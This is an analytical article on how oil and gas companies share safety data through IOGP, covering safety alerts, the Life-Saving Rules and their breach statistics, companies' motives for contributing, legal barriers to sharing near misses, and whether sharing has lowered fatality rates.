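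Companies also seem reluctant to conclude that they failed to learn from earlier incidents. According to IOGP's draft report on the 2025 data, companies assigned the standard causal factor "Failure to report/learn from events" to only nine fatal incidents in ten years, and to none in 2025. Frost, who studied all the 2025 narratives, wrote that the industry had seen similar fatal incidents before in every case. A company may not count a repeat as a failure to learn if the earlier accident happened somewhere else, but preventing such repeats is the main reason to share narratives.

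### How alerts reached other companies

IOGP published its annual incident narratives for 2025 in June 2026, so other companies could have waited about 17 months to read about an accident in January 2025. A safety alert could reach them much sooner. The company, a regulator or a supplier could fill in a Word form with as much detail as possible and email it to IOGP with any pictures. People registered on the association's Safety Zone website then received the latest alerts by email.

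That service has ended. The association announced on its *Safety Zone* page that the site was offline and that IOGP was "no longer circulating and sharing safety alerts". It now asks member companies to forward their alerts to Toolbox, which also holds IOGP's earlier alerts. Fatal incident narratives, high potential event reports and well control lessons are still free to read on IOGP's data website.

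The notice does not give a date or reason for the closure. The site was probably still running in November 2024 or later, because one of its last pages directed readers to the data website for well control lessons from "November 2024 onwards".

IOGP did explain why it began working with the Energy Institute. In IOGP's *Partnership with the Energy Institute will further improve learning*, Steve Norton, then its safety director, said that IOGP could have spent years developing its own mobile tool, but that working with the institute was "quicker, cheaper, and more effective". KeyFacts Energy's *IOGP Partnership with EI will further improve learning* (2023) dates the announcement to 30 August 2023, more than a year before the site closed. Norton's comments explain why IOGP did not build an app, but he did not mention ending the alerts.

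Toolbox is probably an improvement for rig workers over the old database, whose filters for country, cause and activity suited a safety analyst at a desk better than a crew about to start a job. It began in 2019 to give frontline workers short texts and videos based on real incidents, according to Energy Institute's *EI collaborates with global energy companies to create workforce health and safety* (2019). Users can browse by activity or type of danger and save material to read offline, according to Energy Institute's *About Toolbox*. Energy Safety Canada's *ESC safety insights now available through the Energy Institute* (2023) lists BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil, Shell and TotalEnergies among the contributors by March 2023.

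The change has left some confusion about who should send alerts where. In its notice, IOGP invites only member companies to forward alerts to Toolbox, but it still has a separate page inviting regulators and suppliers to submit alerts to its own database. A supplier that discovers a fault in its valves could easily follow the wrong instructions. IOGP also now depends on an organisation it does not control to circulate alerts.

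### Lessons from wells

IOGP handles well control incidents more selectively than deaths. Companies submit reports of incidents and near misses, and a subcommittee analyses them without disclosing who sent them. It then sends members the reports that contain something new or relevant, and shares them with a wider audience where appropriate.

At first, very little reached outsiders. The system started in 2012, and by September 2014 the association had issued 24 alerts to its members, according to IOGP's *Well control incidents database submissions a benefit to industry* (2014). Companies had been able to make their alerts public, still anonymously, since earlier that year, and had released three.

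By the end of 2019 members had submitted 172 reports. IOGP's *Review of Well Control Incidents* (2021) summarises what the association's specialists found in them. Human factors contributed to 71% of the incidents. Failures of barriers, the equipment and procedures that keep a well under control, contributed to 67%, inadequate risk assessment to 59% and problems with procedures to 51%. Most incidents had several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100. In the most common type of barrier failure, a crew had a barrier in place but then disabled it or failed to maintain it.

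These percentages are rough. IOGP does not control the quality of the reports, and the reviewers relied on their own experience to fill gaps in the information. IOGP also does not assume that the 172 incidents are representative of the industry. Still, reviews of the 2014 and 2015 reports had identified similar factors, which makes it less likely that the pattern came from one unusual batch. Only employees of member companies can read the full review. The public gets a short summary with advice that is much more general than the individual lessons, such as holding a safety discussion before removing a barrier.

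### The Life-Saving Rules

The Life-Saving Rules are IOGP's attempt to reduce hundreds of incident narratives, more than a crew can read before starting work, to a few instructions that fit on a card. To write the first set, IOGP analysed 1,484 fatal incidents from 1991 to 2010 and 1,173 high potential events from 2000 to 2010. In the report that introduced the current rules, IOGP (2018) estimated that following the original ones could have prevented around 70% of the deaths.

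The association dates the original rules to 2010, but the revision history in the same report dates the first version to February 2012. The later date fits better with an analysis that included incidents from 2010. According to IOGP's *Life-Saving Rules* page, there were 18 rules at first, eight "core" and ten "supplemental".

IOGP cut the number of rules to nine in 2018, mainly to persuade more companies to use the same set. Contractors make up over 80% of the workforce and suffer around 80% of the deaths, and many work for several operators. If each operator has its own rules, these workers have to remember which ones apply on each job. IOGP therefore asks companies to adopt all nine without adding more or changing the wording or icons, though they may add their logo.

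For the revision, IOGP started with 710 deaths in 492 fatal incidents from 2008 to 2017. It excluded process safety events, aviation accidents and security incidents because the rules cover only what an individual worker can control. That left 450 deaths in 412 incidents. IOGP then removed 38 incidents with too little information, which left 405 deaths. The nine rules addressed 330 of these, or 81%. IOGP later found another 46 deaths in process safety events that the rules might have prevented, which brought the total to 376.

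The 376 deaths are 53% of the original 710, so the rules cover much less than the 81% figure suggests. The rules also leave out most of the worst accidents. The 80 incidents that IOGP set aside at the start killed an average of more than three people each, 260 in total, while the remaining 412 killed an average of 1.1. IOGP has since issued a separate set of ten "process safety fundamentals" for frontline crews, based on 56 events that killed 128 people between 2007 and 2017, as JPT reported.

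The table shows, for each rule, the number of deaths that IOGP matched to it in its 2018 analysis and the number of fatal incidents in the draft report on the 2025 data. The 2025 figures add up to 34 of that year's 40 fatal incidents.

| Rule | What the worker must do, in brief | Deaths, 2008–2017 | Fatal incidents, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line of fire | Keep clear of moving objects, vehicles, pressure releases and falling objects | 135 | 12 |
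| Driving | Wear a seatbelt, keep to the speed limit and stay off the phone | 45 | 3 |
| Safe mechanical lifting | Check the equipment and never walk under a hanging load | 38 | 6 |
| Working at height | Stay tied to an approved anchor point | 33 | 3 |
| Energy isolation | Check that power and pressure are off before starting | 26 | 4 |
| Confined space | Get authorisation and confirm that the air is safe | 21 | 1 |
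| Bypassing safety controls | Get authorisation before disabling safety equipment | 16 | 2 |
| Work authorisation | Have a valid permit if the job needs one | 10 | 1 |
| Hot work | Keep flammable material away from sparks and flames | 6 | 2 |
| Total | | 330 | 34 |

Following the rules depends on the employer as much as the worker, who cannot tie on to an anchor point that the company has not installed or wear a seatbelt in a vehicle that has none. IOGP calls the rules a "final barrier" for when management systems and procedures have failed, and tells workers not to start a job if they cannot follow the rules. In 2021 it added checklists for crews to complete on site immediately before starting work.

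### What the breach figures mean

Since the 2018 revision, between 75% and 93% of each year's fatal incidents have involved a breach of at least one rule, according to Frost. In 2025 the figure was 85%. Most of the year-to-year variation could be chance, because there are so few fatal incidents each year. The draft's tables imply a breach in 14 of 15 fatal incidents in 2021 (93%) and 13 of 17 in 2023 (76%), and a steady underlying share of 85% could easily produce both results. From 2021 to 2025, 104 of 122 fatal incidents (85%) involved a breach.

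"Breach" may be too strong a word. In the draft, IOGP says it checked whether a rule applied to each incident description and that the rules "may have" prevented the incidents they covered. For the 2018 data, JPT reported that 23 of 27 fatal incidents "related to" the rules. A short narrative may show that a load fell on someone standing below it without showing whether that person knew the load was there. The matching also takes judgement. Under the old rules, the share of fatal incidents matched to a rule rose from 58% in 2016 (reported by JPT) to 87% in 2017 (reported by IOGP), a larger jump than chance would usually produce.

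These figures may show that IOGP chose the right hazards. The analysts based the nine rules on accidents up to 2017, and the rules still fit most of the fatal accidents that came later. This is a fairer test than the 81%, because the later accidents could not have influenced the choice of rules. It also suggests that the narratives help predict how people will die in later accidents.

The line of fire rule makes the test easier to pass, however, because it is so broad. The other rules concern particular jobs, while this one requires workers to keep out of the way of anything that might hit or crush them. Almost any death from a moving object would fit, so the rule describes the accident as much as it offers a way to prevent it. The other eight rules still cover 22 of the 40 fatal incidents in 2025, or 55%.

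The other reading, which Frost shares, is that knowing the hazard has not been enough. He wrote that "the risks are not new" and blamed the inconsistent use of controls that already work. Some years earlier, OE Digital's *Analyzing the psychology behind the safety statistics* had reported IOGP's warning that people were still dying in the same types of accident as more than a decade before.

These two readings are compatible, and the evidence supports both. If the rules had prevented many of the fatal accidents they cover, those accidents should now make up a smaller share of all fatal accidents. Suppose the rules cover 80 of every 100 fatal accidents. If they prevented half of those 80 and none of the others, they would cover 40 of the remaining 60, or 67%. The actual share has stayed around 85%. But this is weak evidence that the rules have failed, because there is no comparable figure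 from before 2018, and other safety measures may have reduced the accidents the rules don't cover just as much.

The share also cannot show whether the work is getting safer. It was 86% in 2024 and 85% in 2025, although the number of fatal incidents almost doubled. To find out how well the rules work, IOGP would need to know how often crews follow them on days when nobody dies, and whether companies that use them have fewer deaths than similar companies that do not. Shell had 75% fewer deaths after introducing its own rules in 2009, according to OE Digital, but that comparison cannot separate the effect of the rules from the effects of everything else Shell changed.

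Wider adoption of the rules does not guarantee fewer deaths. The International Marine Contractors Association (IMCA) supports them as a common standard for the whole industry, but its statement *The IOGP Life-Saving Rules* (2020) also reported 18 deaths among its contractor members in 2019, the most for some years.

A broken rule does not prove that the victim was careless. IOGP cites one member company that re-examined 353 incidents in which it had suspected someone of breaking a rule or procedure. In 90% of them it found causes in its own systems, such as unclear procedures, a shortage of skills or resources, and misleading labels or alarms. These incidents did not all involve the Life-Saving Rules, and all came from a single company, although IOGP says that other members have had similar experience. If the same is true of fatal accidents, printing the rules on more cards will do little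 to prevent them. The company would have to change the job so that the crew can follow the rules, by installing an anchor point, rewriting the procedure or allowing enough time for the checks.

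## Why companies contribute without being required to

IOGP's data are free for everyone, as Frost reminded the industry, so a member could read every accident narrative and compare its injury rates with the published tables without contributing any data. Contributing nothing would save it some work and possibly some embarrassment, but most members with oil and gas operations send their figures anyway.

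### What "voluntary" means

IOGP lets each company decide whether to submit data. It could make submission a condition of membership, as the pipeline contractors' association, IPLOCA, does. In *News from the HSE & CSR Committee*, IPLOCA's safety committee reminded regular members that they have to send in their annual statistics.

The law does require companies to record or report some work injuries. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires most employers with more than ten employees to record work injuries that lead to death, days off work, restricted work or medical treatment beyond first aid. IOGP counts nearly the same categories in its total recordable injury rate (TRIR). In Britain, the Reporting of Injuries, Diseases and Dangerous Occurrences Regulations 2013 require companies to tell the authorities about deaths, certain serious injuries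 and injuries that keep someone from their normal work for more than seven days.

Regulators also compile statistics from what companies report to them. Australia's offshore regulator, NOPSEMA, published a quarterly set of performance data in its magazine, *the Regulator* (2018). Members of the International Regulators' Forum, founded in 1994, collect data on incidents and releases and discuss them at their meetings, according to its *Communique IRF Canada October 2025* (2025).

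Companies' legal duties to record and report injuries only partly overlap with what IOGP requests. A worker in Britain who misses two days with a sprained wrist counts in IOGP's figures, but the employer does not normally have to report the injury to the authorities. American employers record injuries to the people they supervise from day to day, so a drilling contractor usually records its own crew's injuries, while IOGP asks the operator for them. No national law requires a company to combine its injury figures from different countries and send the total to a trade association.

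Companies usually have no choice about recording deaths and serious injuries, but they can choose whether to share those records. They have more freedom with near misses and with written accounts of incidents, where they also decide how much to explain.

### Which members take part

For 2023, 58 of the 71 members that ran oil and gas operations sent injury data, or 82%. IOGP also publishes the number of contributors for every year since 1985:

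| Year | Companies | Hours worked (millions) | Contractors' share of hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 22 | 656 | 37% |
| 1990 | 31 | 721 | 54% |
| 2000 | 44 | 1,634 | 65% |
| 2002 | 35 | 2,121 | 70% |
| 2010 | 42 | 3,411 | 79% |
| 2014 | 52 | 4,366 | 78% |
| 2016 | 43 | 2,896 | 77% |
| 2020 | 48 | 2,544 | 72% |
| 2023 | 58 | 3,291 | 73% |
| 2025 | 56 | 3,852 | 77% |

The number of contributing companies is only a rough guide to how willing companies are to share data. Nine fewer contributed for 2002 than for 2000, yet the work hours covered by the data rose by 30%. Large companies were merging in this period, including Chevron with Texaco and Conoco with Phillips, and two contributors that merge are then counted as one. The number of contributors also fell after 2014, but this time hours fell too, by a third. The oil price had collapsed and companies were cutting work, so some of those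 that stopped contributing may have left the association or stopped operating.

The counts also vary a little between publications. JPT reported 44 contributors for 2020, while IOGP's later table has 48, perhaps because some companies sent their data late.

Contractors' share of the reported hours roughly doubled between 1985 and 2010, from less than half to almost four-fifths. Some of this increase reflects the industry's growing use of contractors, but operators may also have become better at collecting their contractors' figures.

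Fewer companies take part when IOGP asks for more data. In 2022 it set up an expert group to agree on a definition of permanent impairment, meaning an injury with lasting effects. According to IOGP, 51 companies supplied data on deaths and permanent impairments for 2024, covering 3.4 billion hours worked. That was five fewer companies and about 18% fewer hours than for the ordinary injury data.

IOGP says that it uses the figures to record performance, follow trends, compare companies and identify where to direct effort. Its former safety director gives similar reasons in *Monthly Reflections June 2025* (Norton, 2025), writing that open reporting helps the industry understand trends and decide where to act. These are the association's reasons for having a database, and companies may contribute to it for different ones. Companies seldom say publicly that they want to protect their reputation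 or limit regulators' involvement, so outsiders have to infer such motives from what companies do.

### Records that companies already keep

The least flattering explanation is that contributing takes almost no extra work. A company that already counts its injuries to comply with the law and inform its own managers only has to send IOGP a copy of the figures.

Kosmos Energy, one of the smallest contributors, shows how little extra work contributing can involve. Its *Safety Performance 2024* (2025) gives 945,048 hours worked in 2023, including contractors' hours. IOGP's list of contributors gives 944,000 for the same year, so both figures almost certainly come from the same records. Kosmos calculates its rates per 200,000 hours, following OSHA's method, and only has to multiply them by five to get IOGP's rates per million hours.

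Larger companies have more to do. They need separate figures for each country and type of work, and IOGP's user guide is 78 pages long. But most of the effort comes in the first year, when a company has to match its own categories to IOGP's. After that, it can reuse the same spreadsheet each year with small changes.

Participation falls as the requests move further from what companies already record, as we would expect if low effort is important. For 2024, 56 companies sent injury data and 51 sent data on permanent impairments, but only 35 sent health indicators, according to JPT's *IOGP, Ipieca Release 2024 Health Performance Report*. The 35 even included members of a second association, Ipieca, which deals with environmental and social issues. The health indicators partly measure how well developed a company's health programmes are, which somebody at the company has to assess.

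The same pattern appears within the injury data. All 58 contributors for 2023 reported deaths, lost work day cases and restricted work day cases, but five, including BP, ConocoPhillips and Equinor, did not report how many days the injured people missed. These three companies have ample resources to count the days, but they may not use that measure themselves.

The numbers may also be lower because companies care less about health indicators, or are more reluctant to disclose a lost hand than a sprained ankle. The low burden of contributing helps explain why companies don't refuse, but they still need some reason to agree, because sending nothing is even less of a burden.

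### A yardstick for managers and boards

A company needs other companies' figures to judge whether its own injury rate is good. IOGP provides them, and some companies cite the comparison publicly. Tullow Oil, a London-listed company that operates mainly in Africa, reported a lost time injury rate (LTIR) of 0.09 in its annual report for 2019 and described it as top quartile against IOGP's figures. Its rate had been 0.28 the year before.

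Executive pay can also depend on safety figures. In its report for 2013, Tullow Oil said it set executive directors' performance-related pay using a scorecard that included environment, health and safety alongside shareholder returns, production and costs. A board can set its own safety targets without using IOGP's figures, but it needs to know what other companies achieve to judge whether a target is too easy.

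The *Safety, Security, Health and Environment* policy of PTTEP, Thailand's national exploration company, makes managers responsible for "top-quartile" performance. PTTEP's *Performance Summary of Material Topics* lists its 2025 targets as an LTIR of no more than 0.06 and a TRIR of no more than 0.50. In IOGP's draft table for that year, a company needed an LTIR of about 0.05 and a TRIR of about 0.46 to be in the best quarter. The targets are so close to these limits that PTTEP may well have based them on earlier IOGP tables. It missed both targets, with an LTIR of 0.12 and a TRIR of 0.54, but did better than the average for all contributors.

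Companies' injury rates are harder to compare without a common method. Kosmos's TRIR for 2023 was 2.12 per million hours worked, about two and a half times IOGP's average of 0.84. Kosmos reported it as 0.42 because it used a different number of hours, so a hurried investor might conclude that its rate was half the average. Kosmos states its method in a footnote, and it had only two recordable injuries all year, so neither comparison is strong evidence of how safe its work was. The industry's own *Sustainability reporting guidance for the oil and gas industry* (IPIECA, API and IOGP, 2020) warns that companies' figures are not always directly comparable and mentions separate benchmarking studies by associations as an option.

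Many companies with poor results contribute, which suggests that advertising good results is not the main reason companies take part. In the draft table for 2025, 17 of the 51 companies had at least one death. Of the 50 companies with a TRIR, 31 were above the overall rate of 0.75. More than half can be above the overall rate because IOGP weights it by hours worked, and several very large companies report low rates.

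Equinor, the Norwegian state-controlled company, contributes data even though the comparison with IOGP's average is unflattering. It had 2.3 injuries per million hours in 2025, according to JPT's *Equinor Reports Increase in Safety for 2025*. That is about three times IOGP's average, though the rates are not strictly comparable because Equinor's may cover refineries and other work outside IOGP's scope. Equinor's rate is slightly better than IOGP's figure for Norway alone, 2.67. A safety manager would learn more from the Norwegian comparison, but neither may be useful for publicity.

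Companies can also choose the measure that suits them. Tullow Oil reported no lost time injuries for 2025, but its TRIR of 1.02 was worse than average. Petrobras, Brazil's national oil company, treats TRIR as one of its top measures. It reported 0.67 for 2024, down from 2.15 when it started a safety programme in 2016 (Petrobras' *Occupational safety, health, and well-being*). IOGP's average for 2024 was 0.81.

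By publishing their rates, these companies give up some of the anonymity that IOGP offers. Only one row in the 2025 table combines a TRIR of 1.02 with an LTIR of zero, so it is probably Tullow's. All the recordable injuries in that row were among contractors. PTTEP's two rates also match only one row. These companies evidently do not regard their rates as secret, which helps explain why they send them to IOGP.

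The desire for a benchmark explains why companies want the database to exist better than it explains why each one contributes. A company that contributed nothing could still calculate its own rates and compare them with the published tables. But it would have to follow IOGP's definitions to do so, which is most of the work of contributing.

### Too few deaths to learn from alone

Even a large company has too few fatal accidents to see which kinds are common. NOPSEMA's chief executive made a similar point about disasters in 2018, on the thirtieth anniversary of the Piper Alpha explosion in the North Sea. He wrote that a major accident is extremely unlikely given the millions of hours people work offshore, but that it can kill many people.

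Fatal accidents are rare at any single company. From 2021 to 2025, IOGP recorded 0.74 fatal incidents per 100 million hours worked. Half of the contributors for 2023 reported fewer than 16 million hours, so at that rate a company in the middle of the list would expect one every eight or nine years. Only nine of the 58 worked enough hours to expect at least one a year. Even ADNOC, the largest, would expect about three a year, which is far too few to show whether falls from height kill more people than lifting accidents.

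Pooling data solves this problem. JPT's *Industry Safety Data*, a summary of a paper on IOGP's figures, describes trends that not even the largest companies could see in their own data. From 2014 to 2016, for example, the rates of recordable and lost time injuries fell while the fatal accident rate (FAR) rose. A company that tracked only the first two rates would have thought its safety was improving. The FAR fell by 36% the next year, which weakens the example a little and shows that even three years of pooled data can mislead.

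Frost wrote that in 2026 IOGP would also request data on incidents that could have caused death or permanent impairment under slightly different circumstances. These should far outnumber deaths, so patterns should appear sooner, provided that companies agree on which incidents could have been that serious.

The nine largest contributors, including ADNOC, Chevron, Eni, Petrobras and Shell, supplied 59% of the hours reported for 2023. They give the others far more data than they receive, so they have less to learn from the pool than small companies do. This suggests that learning is not the main reason companies contribute.

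A small company has little reason to think its own figures matter. Kosmos supplied less than 0.03% of the hours for 2023, and leaving it out would not have noticeably changed the worldwide rates. This is a standard free-rider problem, because every company benefits from the pool but each would be slightly better off if the others did the work. Incident narratives are an exception, because a small company can have an unusual accident that teaches everyone something new.

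The 13 operating members that sent nothing for 2023 could still read the results, so IOGP has no strong penalty for free riding. It does have a mild one, because it publishes the contributors' names and members can see who is missing. Many of these companies are also partners in the same oil fields and send people to the same committees, where it could be awkward to ask for other companies' lessons without offering any. That pressure may be enough to get companies to contribute when doing so takes so little work, although no company in IOGP's list gives this as its reason.

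### One company's disaster and everyone's reputation

People may blame the whole industry for one company's oil spill or explosion. A disaster at one company can then lead to lower share prices, public opposition and stricter rules for all of them, so careful companies have a selfish reason to help careless ones.

Scholars have studied this idea mostly in other industries. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees described how American nuclear companies set up a joint safety institute after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, because another accident at any plant could have put them all out of business. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Michael Barnett and Andrew King found that an accident at one American chemical company also lowered the share prices of others, and that this effect became smaller after the industry set up a joint programme of self-regulation.

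Oil companies might well reason the same way, but these studies do not show that they do. One way to check is to see whether more companies sent data after the industry's worst disasters.

Piper Alpha exploded in July 1988 and killed 167 men. IOGP's predecessor had started collecting figures three years earlier, so the disaster cannot have been the original reason for sharing data. The number of contributors rose from 30 for 1987 to 35 for 1988, but fell to 31 for 1990. After Deepwater Horizon in 2010, the number rose from 42 that year to 52 for 2014. That looks more like a response to the accident, but the industry was also growing. The oil price was high for most of those years, and reported hours rose by 28%.

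Disasters seem to have had more influence on what companies share. IOGP created its system for well control incidents because of Deepwater Horizon, and it introduces its process safety statistics by saying that the industry had looked for better measures "in response to a number of major incidents". These additions make sense if companies fear another disaster, since injury rates are a poor measure of the risk of one. But the timing fits both fear for a shared reputation and an ordinary wish not to kill people, so it doesn't show which motive led companies to make them.

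This explanation does not account well for anonymity. Companies that depend on each other's conduct should want to know who is endangering them, and the American nuclear institute told chief executives how other companies' plants had scored. An IOGP member can see that company K has four times the average injury rate, but cannot put pressure on company K unless it can work out which company that is. The database can therefore help a careless company that wants to improve, but it gives other members little power over a company that doesn't want to.

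### Keeping regulators satisfied

Companies may also share data to persuade regulators that they can manage safety themselves. Regulators have asked them to share more. According to OEUK's *Key safety conference to open* (2018), the British industry association worked with the regulators' forum to organise a conference in Aberdeen in June 2018 for the anniversary of the Piper Alpha disaster, and almost 700 people attended. The regulators held their annual meeting there at about the same time and invited industry associations to speak.

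IOGP's *Playing by the rules* reports that Wendy Brown, the association's environment director, brought four requests, the first of which was for the regulators to help companies share safety data with each other. This led to more discussion than any other topic. Several regulators complained that companies did not share enough, in many cases because of "perceived legal issues". They thought that airlines did much better, and the participants saw the US Federal Aviation Administration as a promising example, since it had given airlines confidence that being candid would not lead to court cases against them.

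The complaint is more credible because the association under criticism published it. But IOGP had raised the subject itself and wanted the regulators' help, perhaps because only governments can change the legal position, so the account is more complicated than regulators demanding data and companies reluctantly giving way.

A year later in The Hague, the International Regulators' Forum (2019) again asked associations and individual companies for stronger safety leadership, and listed "learning and knowledge sharing across the industry" among its priorities. It added that it was deciding how best to influence the industry.

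By 2021 the International Regulators' Forum had chosen a method, described in its *Problem Statement Initiative* (2021). The regulators write down a problem, and associations such as IOGP develop a solution. One of the first three problems was the quality of accident investigations and how companies share and apply what they learn, with Brazil's regulator as the contact. The forum said taking part could support companies' "social license to operate", meaning public acceptance of their work. It also listed "legal powers to enact change" among the regulators' advantages, a clear hint to companies that regulators might act if the industry did not.

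This pressure may explain some of what companies have done recently, but it cannot explain why they started, because they had already been sending figures for nine years when the regulators formed their forum. The calls of 2018 and 2019 had no obvious effect on participation, which rose from 46 companies for 2018 to 48 for both 2019 and 2020. Any effect on the quality of the narratives would be harder to see.

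Geography is another difficulty. The forum had 11 member countries in 2019, including the United States, Brazil, Norway and Britain. Those countries accounted for only about 26% of the hours reported to IOGP for 2023, and even that share includes onshore work, which the forum doesn't cover. ADNOC, Kuwait Oil Company and Qatar's national companies do most of their work in countries outside the forum. Their governments may want them to contribute, since a state that owns an oil company can give it instructions without passing a law. But that would be a different kind of pressure, and it makes it harder to say what "voluntary" means for state-owned companies.

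A modest version of the explanation is more convincing. A company or association with its own figures can answer a regulator's criticism with evidence, and contributing is an easy way to ensure those figures exist. This would have applied in 1985 as much as in 2018, and in countries that never joined the forum.

### What holds companies back

The same companies that send injury rates every year are much more cautious about sharing near misses. The American offshore regulator, BSEE, encountered this caution when it tried to set up a voluntary system for sharing near-miss reports. In 2014 it approached the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE), and the two organised a two-day summit in April 2016, which oil companies, service companies and IOGP helped to plan.

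*Assessing the Processes, Tools, and Value of Sharing and Learning From Offshore* (JPT, 2016) gives an account by Roland Moreau, an SPE board member who had recently retired from ExxonMobil. The planners had widened the scope from near misses to any data companies could learn from, starting with US offshore waters. They proposed a system purely for learning, not for measuring the performance of the industry or any company. Participants at the summit still had to address several reasons companies might refuse to join.

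One deterrent to sharing was legal discovery, the process by which each side in a lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other. Suppose a valve fails to close during a test and nobody is hurt. The company writes a frank report and shares it. A year later a valve of the same type fails and kills someone, and the family's lawyers use the report to argue that the company knew about the danger. Removing the company's name from the published version does not help, because the original is still in the company's files and possibly in the association's.

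A company may have to disclose a report in a lawsuit even if it has never shared it, so sharing may add less risk than its lawyers fear. The regulators in Aberdeen may have had this in mind when they called the legal issues "perceived". But sharing still adds some risk, because it creates more copies and reveals to outsiders that the report exists. In some cases, the company can also lose its right to keep legal advice confidential. Sharing injury rates carries much less of this risk, since a rate of 0.75 does not show what anyone knew about a particular hazard.

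Confidentiality was a separate concern. Even if the law kept a report out of court, a competitor or journalist might recognise the accident. The summit's plans therefore called for protecting commercially sensitive information and the identity of those who submit reports.

The planners also heard warnings against adding to the reporting that regulators and associations already required. Companies can send a copy of existing figures with little effort, but a new system with its own definitions creates more work. An offshore company in the United States might have to describe one accident in three different ways, for BSEE, IOGP and the new system.

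Some companies were also unsure what they would get in return. The Ocean Energy Safety Institute, which several Texas universities ran, had earlier held a forum in Houston on barriers to data sharing. EKT Interactive's *Eliminating Barriers to Data Sharing and Solutions*, an attendee's account, describes the "value proposition for companies" as one of the recurrent themes. Everyone there wanted safer work, the attendee wrote, but many said that companies needed to know what they wanted from the data before sharing any.

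The summit ended with plans for more workshops and a volunteer pilot that would test, among other things, whether companies were collecting the right data. Two years later the legal problem remained. Phil Kirk, head of the oil company Chrysaor, told the Aberdeen conference that operators had recently been only one safety barrier away from an incident, and that the industry had to find a way to tell its lawyers to "get lost". *Piper Alpha conference* (Duckett, 2018) also reported a speech in which Steve Rae, who had survived the explosion, called for regulators to make companies share their safety data.

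A legal duty to report would deal with free riding, because no company could take lessons from others without sharing any. It would not, on its own, deal with the fear of lawsuits. A company could have lawyers help write a short, careful report that admits nothing, which would satisfy the rule but teach other crews very little. The aviation arrangement that the regulators admired addresses this fear by protecting people who report candidly.

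## Whether the sharing has made the industry safer

Sharing candid accident reports carries some legal risk, so it matters whether the reports prevent accidents. IOGP's best evidence that the work has become safer is the long fall in the fatal accident rate (FAR). Steve Norton, then IOGP's safety director, said in July 2025 that the rate had dropped by more than 90% since 1985, JPT reported.

The fatal accident rate (FAR), the number of deaths per 100 million hours worked, was 0.77 in 2024. This was less than a tenth of the 1985 rate, which must therefore have been above 7.7. At that rate, more than 50 people died in the 656 million hours that companies reported for 1985. The same rate in 2024 would have meant about 320 deaths in 4,159 million hours, instead of 32. Even after rising in 2025, FAR was more than 80% below its 1985 level.

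The pooled data might have helped by showing trends that single companies miss. In *Eliminating fatalities from the upstream oil and gas industry*, Hawkes (2019) gives an example from his time as IOGP's safety director. After FAR had risen for two years in a row, IOGP started Project Safira in 2016 to prevent deaths from process safety events, aircraft and vehicles, and to get the whole industry to use one set of Life-Saving Rules. Hawkes says members reported an average of 85 deaths a year in the five years leading up to 2015. From 2021 to 2025 the average was 33, and hours worked fell much less than deaths.

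The timing only loosely fits this account. FAR had already dropped by 36% in 2017, the year before IOGP published the nine rules, and an unusually high rate tends to fall afterwards even without any intervention. Hawkes also acknowledged that the hazards were already familiar.

### What else could explain the fall

Although the reporting companies have changed a great deal since 1985, when there were only 22, this cannot easily explain the 90% fall in the death rate. Much safer newcomers could have lowered the average even if the original companies had not improved. But if the original companies had kept their old rate and worked the same 656 million hours in 2024 as in 1985, they alone would have had more than 50 deaths, well above the total for all members. Unless most of their work has since ended or passed to companies that don't report, the work itself must have become safer.

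The growth of contracting doesn't explain the fall either, because contractors' share of deaths is about the same as their share of the workforce. If operators have become better at collecting their contractors' figures, they now report deaths they would once have missed, so the true improvement would be larger than the reported one.

A stronger rival explanation is that offshore work was already getting safer before IOGP collected any data. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Safety in the Offshore Environment*, Charlie Williams of the Center for Offshore Safety, an industry body, said that the lost time injury rate in US waters fell by 98% between 1968 and 2007. If the decline was steady, the rate had already fallen by about four-fifths by 1985, when IOGP's database began. The decline may have been uneven, however, and the figure is for injuries, not deaths.

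Another speaker, the independent consultant Bud Danenberger, gave reasons that are mostly unrelated to sharing statistics. Shallow pockets of gas used to be a major danger to drilling crews. Companies reduced it by surveying the seabed better, drilling less often where gas was likely and fitting equipment to divert the gas from the rig. Between 1984 and 2010 they drilled about 25,000 wells in US federal waters without a death from fire or explosion during drilling. Danenberger credited training, research and appropriate regulation.

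Governments and standards bodies also acted after the worst disasters. After Piper Alpha, European regulators adopted the "safety case", which requires a company to show how it will control an installation's major hazards. The Journal of Petroleum Technology's *Post-Macondo Focus on Safety* (2020) counts 100 new and revised standards from the American Petroleum Institute between 2010 and 2015. The US government made safety management systems compulsory offshore.

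These explanations don't rule out that sharing helped. People who write standards and train crews use accident reports, so some of the improvement credited to better rules may be due to the companies that described what went wrong. The worldwide FAR cannot separate the effect of sharing from the effect of better rules.

### Looking for a fair comparison

A better test would compare companies that contribute to IOGP with similar companies that don't, before and after the contributors joined. The companies would need to do the same kind of work in the same country, because regulators' requirements differ between countries. For example, the US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, found in its *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 3* (2016) that Britain expected offshore companies to analyse how people might fail at safety-critical tasks, while the United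 States did not.

There appears to be no published study comparing the safety records of companies that share data with IOGP and companies that don't. IOGP's database could not support one alone, because it has no figures for companies that don't contribute. A national regulator could come closer, since it receives accident reports from both groups. But well-run companies may be more willing to contribute, which would make sharing look more effective than it is. Companies that contribute nothing can also learn from the published narratives, which would hide some of the benefit.

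Researchers have made such comparisons for Responsible Care, a programme that the US chemical industry's trade association started in 1989. Public opinion of the industry had collapsed after accidents such as the Bhopal disaster in India, which killed thousands of people. Every member of the association had to adopt codes of practice on matters such as pollution and process safety. Members assessed their own progress. When King and Lenox studied the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

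King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions that US law requires factories to report. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect for its size and type of product. Companies with relatively high emissions were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox found no sign that the programme helped, but they were cautious about saying that it did harm, because the difference was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for fixed differences between companies.

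The chemical industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the same period. Anyone who looked only at that total could have wrongly credited Responsible Care with the fall, and could make the same mistake by crediting IOGP's data sharing with the fall in its FAR. King and Lenox also suggested that the programme might have improved non-members more than members, by drawing outsiders' attention to the non-members.

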